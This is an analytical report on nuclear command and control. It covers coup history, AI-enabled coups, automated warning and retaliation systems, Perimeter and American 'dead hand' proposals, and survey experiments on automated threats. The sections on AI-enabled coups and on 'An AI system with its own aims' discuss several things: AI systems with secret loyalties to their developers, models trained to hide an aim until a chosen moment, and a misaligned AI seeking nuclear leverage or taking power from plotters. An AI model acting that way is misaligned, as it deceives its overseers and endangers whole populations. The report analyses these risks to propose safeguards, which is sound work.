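The American rule began as a restraint on the military. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) describes how President Truman learned after the bombing of Nagasaki that his commanders planned to drop a third bomb on 19 August 1945. He told them not to use any more without his explicit approval.

Codes and locks back up these rules. Several states use codes to authenticate an order and separate enabling codes to unlock the missile or warhead, usually through a device called a permissive action link. The lock stops a thief or rogue crew with a weapon but no code, though not a group that controls the officials who hold the codes. A group that governed the country for long enough could also have its own engineers replace the locks.

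Most states also require at least two people to act together at each important step. Launching an American land-based missile normally takes four officers in two separate capsules. But these officers check only whether an order is valid, and they can't tell from a valid code whether the person who sent it has just seized power from the rest of the government.

Lin (2025) therefore has good reason to call humans the most essential element of nuclear command and control. Their obedience is hard to predict in a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research that treats coups as coordination problems. According to this research, a unit is more likely to obey the plotters if they appear to be in control and it expects others to support them.

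### Four occasions when control came under strain

In April 1961 four French generals who opposed Algerian independence began a coup in Algiers, while France was preparing its fourth atomic test in the Algerian Sahara. Technicians moved the device at night to a firing tower about fifty kilometres away and exploded it on 25 April, in bad weather, as the coup was failing. Yves Rocard, a physicist on the programme, later said they had skipped the usual precautions to get rid of the bomb and make the site less interesting to the rebels.

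The test and its date are documented, but Rocard's explanation comes from memory. It suggests that people at the site feared for the device's security, but it doesn't suggest that the generals planned to take it. Tertrais put a question mark after "Nuclear Coup" in the title of his monograph on the episode, which Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) recommends. A single test device would have been a poor weapon, though it might have been useful for bargaining.

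The coup failed because other soldiers did not join it. According to *Algiers putsch of 1961*, an encyclopaedia article, the commanders at Oran and Constantine refused, and President de Gaulle appeared on television in his wartime uniform to ask soldiers and civilians for help. That broadcast may have protected the bomb better than any lock if soldiers' obedience depends on what they expect others to do.

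The American case of 1974 concerned a lawful president. Lewis and Tertrais quote Richard Nixon telling congressmen in November 1973, during the Watergate scandal, that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. Soon after he resigned in August 1974, newspapers reported that James Schlesinger, the secretary of defence, had watched for irregular orders to military units in the last days of the presidency. Later accounts say that he also told commanders to check any nuclear order from Nixon with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, but no written instruction has come to light.

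The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) says that the possibility of a president deciding alone on a first strike became "all too real" in 1974. This overstates the case, because nobody has shown that Nixon was considering a strike. The episode better shows the limits of Schlesinger's authority as secretary of defence. William Perry, who later held the same post, says a president's order need not pass through the secretary, who could not stop it in any case. If Schlesinger gave the instruction, he was asking officers to respect a veto he did not legally have.

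On 18 August 1991 a group of Soviet officials, including the defence minister, cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his holiday home in Crimea. Gorbachev lost the use of his nuclear briefcase, which by most accounts the officers in charge of it took back to Moscow. The coup collapsed on 21 August.

The briefcase was a communication device and, according to Lewis and Tertrais, "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a launch, so this was less dangerous than it sounds. They cite Bruce Blair's view that the president and defence minister had the right to use the weapons, while the chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the forces together had the ability. The plotters therefore needed the generals far more than the briefcase. According to later accounts, the heads of the missile forces, air force and navy agreed to ignore any launch order from the plotters. That is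 plausible, but these accounts come from men who had strong reason to distance themselves from a failed coup. There is also no good evidence that the plotters wanted to launch anything.

On 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi wrote to colleagues that she had called General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to ask how to prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa later reported that Milley called in senior officers that day and told them to involve him in any launch order.

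Milley maintained that he had only reviewed the existing procedures. In a memorandum to Congress that September, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, he placed himself in the "chain of communication" and outside the chain of command. If the president ordered a launch, the chairman would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure that the president was "fully informed". Pelosi's letter and Milley's memorandum are written records, while the account of what he told the officers relies on interviews. The legal distinction he drew is clear, but it could disappear in practice, because an officer who will not act until the chairman joins the call has given him a veto, at least for a while.

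If the reports are right, Schlesinger and Milley told subordinates whose orders to doubt, which plotters would also have to do. Making this impossible would protect a lawful president from mutiny, but it would also remove the last check on a president who was drunk, deluded or clinging to office.

### The argument that AI makes coups easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would let a few people, or even one, overthrow a government. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse orders. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer have to persuade anyone.

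*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar point about police forces and armies. Governments avoid antagonising their security forces too much, because those forces can refuse orders or stand aside while someone else takes over. Automating these forces would weaken both restraints on governments.

Hidden loyalties are a second danger. An AI system might pass every test and appear to serve the army while secretly working for the head of the company that built it. That executive could order the company's AI systems to build the same loyalty into their successors, which might eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already trained models to hide an aim until a chosen moment. But in 2025 Davidson and his co-authors considered the deception in these models basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to insert a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without anyone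 noticing.

They also worry that a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers use an unreleased system to gather power. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* treats the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model as an early sign of this, because it let a small number of private actors decide who could prepare for the model's hacking abilities. But restricting a dangerous model also keeps it from criminals, and access for several organisations is much less alarming than a monopoly held by one conspirator.

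The argument is strongest on the need for followers. It depends on AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, and the first two dangers also require governments or armies to put such AI in positions of trust. Forethought points out that a coup would not require a fully automated army, because small forces have succeeded before. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

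### How far the argument applies to nuclear command

Those small coups succeeded because most of the army did nothing. A nuclear launch requires specific people to carry out specific tasks, so plotters who want to fire a weapon can't rely on others staying passive. This is the main reason an AI-enabled coup could give a group control of a capital but not of a working nuclear force.

Suppose an unlawful launch order has to pass through ten people, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of recognising and refusing it. The chance that all ten comply is about 11 per cent ($0.8^{10}$). If AI replaces eight of them, the chance rises to 64 per cent ($0.8^2$). But launch crews who receive a valid code can't tell that the order is part of a coup. If only three of the ten know enough to object, the chance that all three comply is about 51 per cent ($0.8^3$), and replacing two of them raises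 it to 80 per cent. The number of people near the top who know where an order came from therefore matters more than the total number in the chain.

AI would be most useful to plotters at the top of government. A head of state who used loyal AI systems to cancel an election or disband the legislature would usually already have nuclear authority, and would only need to stay in office to keep it. Plotters without that authority could use AI to control what the leader reads and hears, or to isolate him from advisers who might object. They could also forge signs of support. In 1961 de Gaulle's broadcast helped turn soldiers against the Algiers coup, and a convincing fake broadcast might have kept some neutral.

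The argument holds only partly for the equipment that authenticates and transmits orders. A hidden loyalty would be harder to guard against than an outside attack on NC3, because the system's owner would have installed the software. Forethought also warns that secretly loyal AI could plant flaws in the systems it helps to design, even if it never runs them. As the United States replaces much of its nuclear command network, it will have to consider whether AI wrote any of the new software, as well as who supplied it. But orders travel by several routes, and a flaw in one of them would not give plotters the codes or the people needed for a launch.

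Crews are a firmer obstacle. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that governments will keep launch decisions in human hands, partly because AI is vulnerable to deliberate deception and has very little relevant data to learn from. Governments might still automate routine work around the crews, and reducing each crew to one person who presses a button on a machine's advice would remove most of the protection.

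Physical custody is the strongest obstacle for now, because guards and technicians have to hand over, move or mount many of the world's warheads, and software cannot do this work. Custody protects China's stored warheads better than those on a submarine already at sea. Forethought expects robots to match human soldiers eventually. Custody would then protect an arsenal only if the government kept those robots away from the storage sites.

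Blocking a launch is easier than ordering one, since plotters could do it by keeping the lawful leader away from a telephone. Cutting off the leader would have less effect in a state that has planned for the loss of its leaders, as Britain has with its letters of last resort.

### What plotters would gain from an arsenal

Nuclear weapons are almost useless for winning a coup. A group that bombed its own capital would destroy the ministries, barracks and supporters it needed, so even a threat to bomb it would be hard to believe.

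The main benefit to plotters of seizing nuclear command would be protection from foreign governments, including, as Lawfare notes, those with overwhelming conventional strength. Even a small chance that the plotters could launch might discourage other countries from rescuing the old government. But if foreign leaders thought that nobody controlled the weapons, they might be more tempted to seize or destroy them.

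This protection matters most to plotters in a country that others could invade. Hardly any foreign army could restore an overthrown government in Washington, even if the United States had no nuclear weapons. A new regime in a smaller nuclear state would gain much more from it.

Pakistan is the closest real example. General Pervez Musharraf, the head of its army, took power in a coup in 1999, a year after the country's nuclear tests. He then set up the National Command Authority, which has controlled the weapons since 2000. Control of the state and army gave him nuclear command without a separate plot. Plotters using AI would probably also take power first and turn to the arsenal afterwards, when officers might accept them as the government.

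### An AI system with its own aims

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes a takeover by the people who control superintelligent AI from a takeover by the AI itself. The second would require an AI that had aims its developers did not intend (misalignment) and could overpower human opposition.

Such a system might have reasons to seek influence over nuclear weapons. Governments could threaten to bomb the data centres it ran on, and it would be safer from attack if it could prevent a launch or credibly threaten one. An arsenal might be especially valuable early on, before the system had robots or other physical means of defending itself.

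The system would have stronger reasons to leave the weapons alone. A nuclear war would wreck the power stations, chip factories and supply lines it depended on, and would probably leave many hostile survivors. Trying to get past guards and crews could also expose its aims while people could still shut it down. A system good enough at deception to control an arsenal could probably gain power more safely through money, persuasion or human allies. If it did have a use for nuclear command, it would more likely want to stop launches than to order them.

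*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests that an AI system might direct a coup remotely, and compares this with the Chilean army's overthrow of Salvador Allende in 1973. The comparison is a useful reminder that popular support may not stop an army, since Allende's coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 per cent six months before the coup. But the Chilean officers had their own motives and commanded their own troops. An AI system without robots would have to find people like them, and they might later refuse to serve it.

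People plotting a coup could also bring about an AI takeover by mistake. Forethought describes a scenario in which a group carries out a coup with AI systems it wrongly believes to be loyal, then loses power to them. If the group had also replaced the officers responsible for the nuclear arsenal with the same systems, it would have removed the people most able to stop the AI takeover.

### Proposed safeguards

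The oldest proposal is to require more than one person's consent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2020) notes that the US emergency management agency already tracks the officials next in line for the presidency and can reach them at any time, so a launch could require agreement from some of them. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* discusses other serious proposals of this kind. A bill in Congress, the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025, would instead bar a president from using nuclear weapons first without a declaration of war.

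Requiring a second official to consent to a launch would make it harder for one person to misuse an arsenal, but it could delay retaliation, or prevent it if an attack killed one of the officials. Requiring the second consent only for first use would avoid most of this problem. The officials would also need independent sources of information. If they all relied on the same AI system to summarise intelligence, a system with a hidden loyalty could mislead all of them.

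Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train models to obey the law and to refuse requests to insert hidden loyalties, and that they give independent auditors access to the models, training data and training code. They also propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers is not enough by itself, because they might all use the same company's AI to write their software.

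Another proposal is to give autonomous weapons an off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI. This makes sense for robots that might surround a parliament, but it could be dangerous in a nuclear command network, because anyone who captured the switch could prevent retaliation.

Clear rules of succession would help too, since officers in a coup need to know whom to obey. Lewis and Tertrais know of no procedure in China for transferring nuclear authority if its leader is suddenly incapacitated, and they expect a succession crisis if that happens. Pakistani officials told them that six civilians come before the first military officer in Pakistan's line of succession.

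These measures are easier to adopt before anyone is planning a coup. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the report on LessWrong, warns that leaders who fear an AI-enabled coup may respond by putting their own allies in charge of the AI laboratories. Safeguards that rely on a single trusted overseer would make that easier. This is a good reason to divide oversight between the legislature, the courts and outside auditors.

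## Automating warning and retaliation

Machines can replace people in nuclear command even when no one is plotting a coup. The United States and the Soviet Union began automating parts of the work in the 1960s. The danger depends mostly on which tasks the machines do, since "AI in nuclear command" could mean a program that predicts when a radar will need repair or one that launches missiles.

### Five functions

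Between the launch of an enemy missile and the launch of a reply, there are five functions that software could take over:

| Function | What it involves | How far automation has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detecting a launch and tracking the missile | Largely automatic for decades |
| Assessing | Judging whether it is an attack | Software combines the data, officers judge |
| Advising | Setting out a leader's options | Little public evidence of AI in use |
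| Relaying orders | Carrying a valid order to the forces | Partly automatic, most of all in the Soviet Perimeter system |
| Deciding to launch | Choosing to use the weapons | No known case without a person |

Mistakes generally get harder to correct further down the table, from a false radar track that an officer can discard to a missile that nobody can recall. But an error in sensing can still cause a launch if the people at later stages accept the information they receive without checking it.

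During the Cold War, sensors already sent launch data automatically to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning headquarters, according to *Defensive Watch* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. An officer there contacted the sensor sites and told the other command centres whether the launch was a threat. People and machines divide the work in a similar way today. According to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), software following fixed rules identifies a launch and its path, then passes the result to operators to validate. A newer NORAD program, Pathfinder, combines data from more than 300 sensors that was previously kept in separate systems.

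Machine learning, in which software finds its own patterns in data, is now entering the assessment stage. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's innovation unit announced plans for technology that would look for connections that analysts might miss between satellite, radar and other intelligence.

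US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Taken literally, the word "informing" means the promise covers assessment and advice as well as the launch itself.

Mishra and Reiner think integration is gaining momentum, and point out that the US nuclear policy review of 2018 did not mention AI. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp are less sure. In 2024 they argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear work had continued, for example on protecting command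 networks from cyberattack. The two views are compatible, because Mishra and Reiner rely largely on what commanders say they want, while Scharre and Depp describe what the Pentagon is concentrating on.

Old equipment also slows automation. Thirty specialists who met in Washington in February 2025 thought much of the American nuclear command system was too dated to run modern AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They knew of no US guidance or measures for deciding which uses of AI to allow.

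Less evidence is available for Russia and China. Viktor Yesin, a retired commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that Perimeter works and has been improved, but the improvements need not involve AI. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step, though the agreement does not rule out using AI for warning and advice.

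### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Automatic warning systems produced false alarms from early on. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, which officers soon recognised as false. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered an object in space as a missile launched from a submarine. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, took the telephone call. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

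The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much more convincing. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that screens at NORAD, the bomber command's headquarters and the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet attack on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

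Accounts of the cause conflict. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified records, calls this a distortion. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow moved onto the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

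The best-known story about the November alarm may actually describe the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blames the exercise tape, which would make this the November alarm. But the June alarm came in the early morning, and the fault that caused it put twos into messages where there should have been zeros, which would fit the report of 2,200 missiles. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him and may have merged the two alarms.

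In June 1980 a NORAD computer that normally sent out messages reporting "000" missiles began reporting 2 and then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. Commanders took no further action because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. The error happened again three days later, and a White House memorandum, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), notes that some crews again started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

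Brown warned Carter to expect more false alerts from unrelated faults, but argued that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action. The record partly supports him, because each time people checked the alarm against the sensors themselves and held back. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, therefore rejects the claim that false warnings nearly led the United States to war.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, objects that the outcome might have been worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm or relations had been tenser. People have received false warnings under great tension at least once, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and did not respond with a nuclear strike, which is reassuring but a very small sample.

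The other side can also see the precautions. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, a defence official would not rule it out, but he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

The faults continued after 1980. The Comptroller General's report to Congress, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, blamed poor management and inadequate computers. In 1985 the GAO, the congressional audit office that the Comptroller General heads, found that false events were still occurring.

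### Petrov in 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, concluded that the system was at fault. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says he decided not to report the warning up the chain of command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Scharre and Depp's 2024 article in War on the Rocks, says he reported it as a malfunction. The difference matters for judging how dangerous the incident was. If Petrov reported a malfunction, his superiors knew about the alarm and his opinion of it, and the outcome depended less on him alone than the popular story suggests.

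Scharre and Depp give two reasons for Petrov's doubt, that the number of missiles was suspiciously low and that the ground radars had not detected them. A programmer could easily have turned the second reason into a rule that no alarm counts until radar confirms it. The first is harder to automate, because Petrov had to know the purpose of an American first strike and why anyone starting one would fire more than a handful of missiles. His reasoning could also have failed, because an enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small attacks might have begun with a small attack.

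Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Soviet leaders could have ordered immediate retaliation. That is possible, but the leaders would also have had to decide whether to believe his report.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Let the chance of an attack in some short period be 1 in 100,000. The sensors catch 99 per cent of attacks, and in a period without an attack they give a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. Out of ten million such periods, 100 contain an attack and the sensors catch 99 of them. The other 9,999,900 periods produce about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

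$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.01.$$

If AI cut false alarms tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to about 9 per cent. A leader who launched on such an alarm would still be wrong ten times out of eleven. Detecting every attack instead of 99 per cent of them would hardly change that chance, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from false alarms.

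As with the intruder in a shared network, the answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand:

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance it is real, with false alarms 1 in 1,000 | Chance it is real, with false alarms 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

The first column comes from officials' political judgement about what the enemy wants and fears, which radar cannot measure. A computer that used a mistaken estimate would repeat the mistake.

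Adding a second sensor helps much more than modestly improving the first. If two independent systems, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises from 1 to 91 per cent, even in quiet times. But the systems must be independent at every stage, including the displays that people read. If a fault in a shared computer makes both give a false alarm 1 time in 10,000, the chance falls back to about 9 per cent. In November 1979, the screens in three command centres agreed because they were all showing the same error. A single AI program that combined data from every sensor could reintroduce this weakness, as it could for an attacker.

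### Scarce data and trusting operators

Software can learn to recognize missile launches from satellite recordings of engine heat during missile tests. Agahi sensibly suggests comparing a suspected launch with those recordings and using AI to spot sensors that are behaving abnormally. Detecting the 1980 fault might not have required AI, since a simple check would have shown that the messages disagreed with the sensors.

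There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so engineers who want software to recognise one have to train it on simulations. These depend on assumptions about the enemy, as an attacker's simulated strikes do. The November 1979 alarm came from a simulated attack, and it convinced operators because it looked the way they expected an attack to look. Software trained on such simulations would probably have identified it as an attack too.

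The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, for estimating the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's study, cites a 1990 review by a US presidential advisory board of how it worked. Soviet officials mostly fed the program information that fitted their belief in American aggressiveness, so its estimates were biased. This bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

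Governments usually answer these worries by promising that a person will check the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, weakens this safeguard. The specialists who met in Washington noted considerable research showing that people assume machines are more reliable than humans and follow a machine's directions even when there are obvious reasons not to. They also feared that officers who relied on AI would lose the skill of judging for themselves.

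Operators' trust in better warning software could cancel out its gain in accuracy. If a warning system gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000 and its operators reject nine out of ten of these, a false alarm gets through 1 time in 10,000. If better software cuts the false alarm rate to 1 in 10,000, but operators come to trust it so completely that they reject none, false alarms get through just as often as before. Operators would also see far fewer false alarms, which would give them less practice in recognising one.

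It is uncertain how strong the bias would be in a nuclear command centre. The officers of 1979 and 1980 did not simply believe their screens, and Petrov distrusted his. But they knew their computers were unreliable, and an AI that had been right for ten years might be harder to doubt.

The US military used AI to help identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran, during which a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people. Agahi cites this conventional strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI's assessments without properly checking the intelligence. But the use of AI in the campaign does not by itself show that officers deferred to AI when they struck the school.

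### What Perimeter did

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is the closest any state is known to have come to automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union developed it because it feared that an American attack on its leaders and command centres would prevent a response. Schwartz and Horowitz and the National Security Archive describe different parts of how it worked, which fit together as follows:

1. Someone activated the system.
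2. Sensors measuring radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it could not, launch authority passed to a few officers in a protected bunker.
5. Those officers could fire special rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

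On this account, people turned the system on and fired the command rockets, while machines sensed an attack, made a crude assessment and relayed orders. The machines also transferred authority to the officers in the bunker, which made Perimeter a kind of predelegation that took effect only after an explosion and a loss of contact. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) places the human decision earlier. Citing David Hoffman's book on Perimeter, it describes the system as "ultrafast and automated" once the Soviet leadership gave the order. The accounts therefore differ on how much choice the officers had, and only Russian archives could settle the question.

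Sources also differ about whether Perimeter still exists. The National Security Archive says only that it may have been in operation as late as the early 1990s. Lowther and McGiffin accept Yesin's statement that it still works. He once commanded the missile forces and should know, but Russia also benefits if its enemies believe him.

Perimeter had one advantage over launch on warning. It waited for nuclear explosions, so a flock of birds or a faulty chip could not have set it off. Leaders who trusted it to retaliate even if they were killed could risk ignoring a doubtful alarm.

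The system was still dangerous. An accident at a weapons base could cause both a single nuclear explosion and a communications failure, and the officers in the bunker would have had little means of finding out that it was an accident. Bruce Blair, the expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that the system left launch orders in the hands of a few people "with so much automation".

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

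Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, proposed in August 2019 that the United States consider an automated system of its own, mainly because leaders might have too little time to respond to an attack. They cited a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch, compared with about 15 minutes for a ballistic missile from a submarine. Stealthy cruise missiles might not show up on radar until very late.

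The 2019 article "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" set out four options for the United States. The country could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, strike pre-emptively when intelligence showed an attack coming, or put its own fast weapons near its enemies to push them into arms control. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, select the response the president had chosen in advance for that kind of attack, and order it.

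Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described this as giving AI control over the launch button. That fairly describes the fourth option, but Lowther and McGiffin were more hesitant about it than their title suggests. They called AI "no panacea" and wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time available to decide, whichever remedy the country chose. They had not dropped the idea by March 2024, when War on the Rocks published their second article, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

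O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes the premise that presidents have less and less time to respond to an attack. Russia's new glide vehicle is harder to track than a ballistic missile, but he says it is slower over a long distance, which gives a president more time. Russia's nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not the bomber base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but have been for decades.

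O'Brien has the stronger argument on gliders and torpedoes. Lowther and McGiffin base their case mainly on the threat from stealthy cruise missiles, but automation is not a very good remedy for it. Automation can shorten the time between an alarm and a response, but it can't act on a missile that the sensors have not detected. Better sensors would help with that, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

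Their system would also be riskier than Perimeter in one important way. They stress that it would go beyond a dead man's switch by choosing a response from its own assessment of the incoming attack. It would therefore act on warnings, and in quiet times ten out of eleven alarms would be false, even with the improved sensors in the earlier calculation. A machine that waited for explosions, as Perimeter did, would avoid most of this problem but would lose any silo missiles the attack destroyed.

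Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge the shortage of data. They note that a program mastered the board game Go through extensive practice, which nuclear war does not allow. O'Brien adds that Go players can always see where the stones are. In a war, the enemy would feed false information to American sensors and attack the links that carry their data, so the software would have to work with incomplete and partly false information.

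However, he agrees with advocates of AI that the volume of information is a problem. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the crisis had ended. During the crisis, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing there were warheads on the island. Software that matched the photographs in October could have been invaluable. But that task is very different from choosing a response in six minutes, because the software would have brought two facts to an analyst's attention, and people would have had days to check them.

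Speed can be a hazard. Schwartz and Horowitz recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear exchange between two automated systems could not be reversed. The Washington specialists raised the possibility that AI meant to give leaders more time might push them to decide sooner, because its analysis would arrive so quickly.

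The best argument for a dead hand is that it would assure retaliation. Like predelegation, it would give an enemy less reason to kill the president, but there are simpler ways to do this. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, letters of last resort on submarines like Britain's, and restoring the ability of the president's aircraft to refuel in flight. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on forces that survive a first strike means accepting the deaths of many Americans. This is true, but an automated launch would not save those people either, because the enemy's warheads would already be on their way. Both approaches protect them only if the threat of retaliation prevents the attack.

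### Whether automated threats are more credible

A state might also automate its weapons to intimidate others. Threats against a nuclear-armed country are hard to make credible because carrying them out would be suicidal. Thomas Schelling, an economist who developed much of deterrence theory, compared such contests to two drivers speeding towards each other, each waiting for the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel may win. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argue that handing the launch decision to a computer could have the same effect, since fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching.

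They tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps the decision to launch himself, while in the other Russia's AI will launch automatically if its warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. Respondents to both versions read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

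The first experiment told people outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second and third left that sentence out, because a real system might allow an override. Members of the public read only one of the two nuclear threats, while members of parliament read both, in random order. The effects of automating the threat were:

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
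|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference, about 39% in both |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | Lower, but perhaps by chance | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed defying an automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin controlled the threat. Automation did not make people significantly more afraid of Russia in general or more eager to spend on defence.

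MPs thought an automated threat no more likely to end in nuclear use than a non-automated one, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that backing down may have seemed easier to justify to voters. The experiments did not test either explanation. Nine points in a sample of 117 is a net shift of only ten or eleven people.

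*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a shorter article for a general audience, reports that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That is accurate for the first experiment but oversimplifies the results of the other two.

Making the threat explicit seems to have mattered more than automating it. The earlier version of the study also reports reactions to a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised MPs' opposition to defying him by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automation added another 0.18. A Russian leader could therefore have got about two-thirds of the combined effect by making the threat explicit, without giving up any control.

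In the scenario, the threatening state also doesn't have to prove that the machine is on and that nobody can turn it off, which would be its hardest task. Schwartz and Horowitz think even an uncertain claim might frighten an opponent, and suggest that a demonstration could make it more believable. But an opponent would have good reason to suspect a hidden off-switch, since hardly any leader would want to be without one.

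A leader who really gave up the switch would be risking his country on the accuracy of his sensors. Perimeter monitored for nuclear explosions, which are rare and hard to mistake. The system in the experiment would have to distinguish NATO missiles and strike aircraft from the many other aircraft over a battlefield, and a single false alarm would be enough to launch a nuclear weapon.

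## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

A system like Perimeter follows rules that people set in advance. In a crisis, an official could instead describe the situation to a language model and ask what to do. Nobody can predict the model's answer from a list of rules, so since 2024 researchers have been putting language models into simulated crises to see what they choose.

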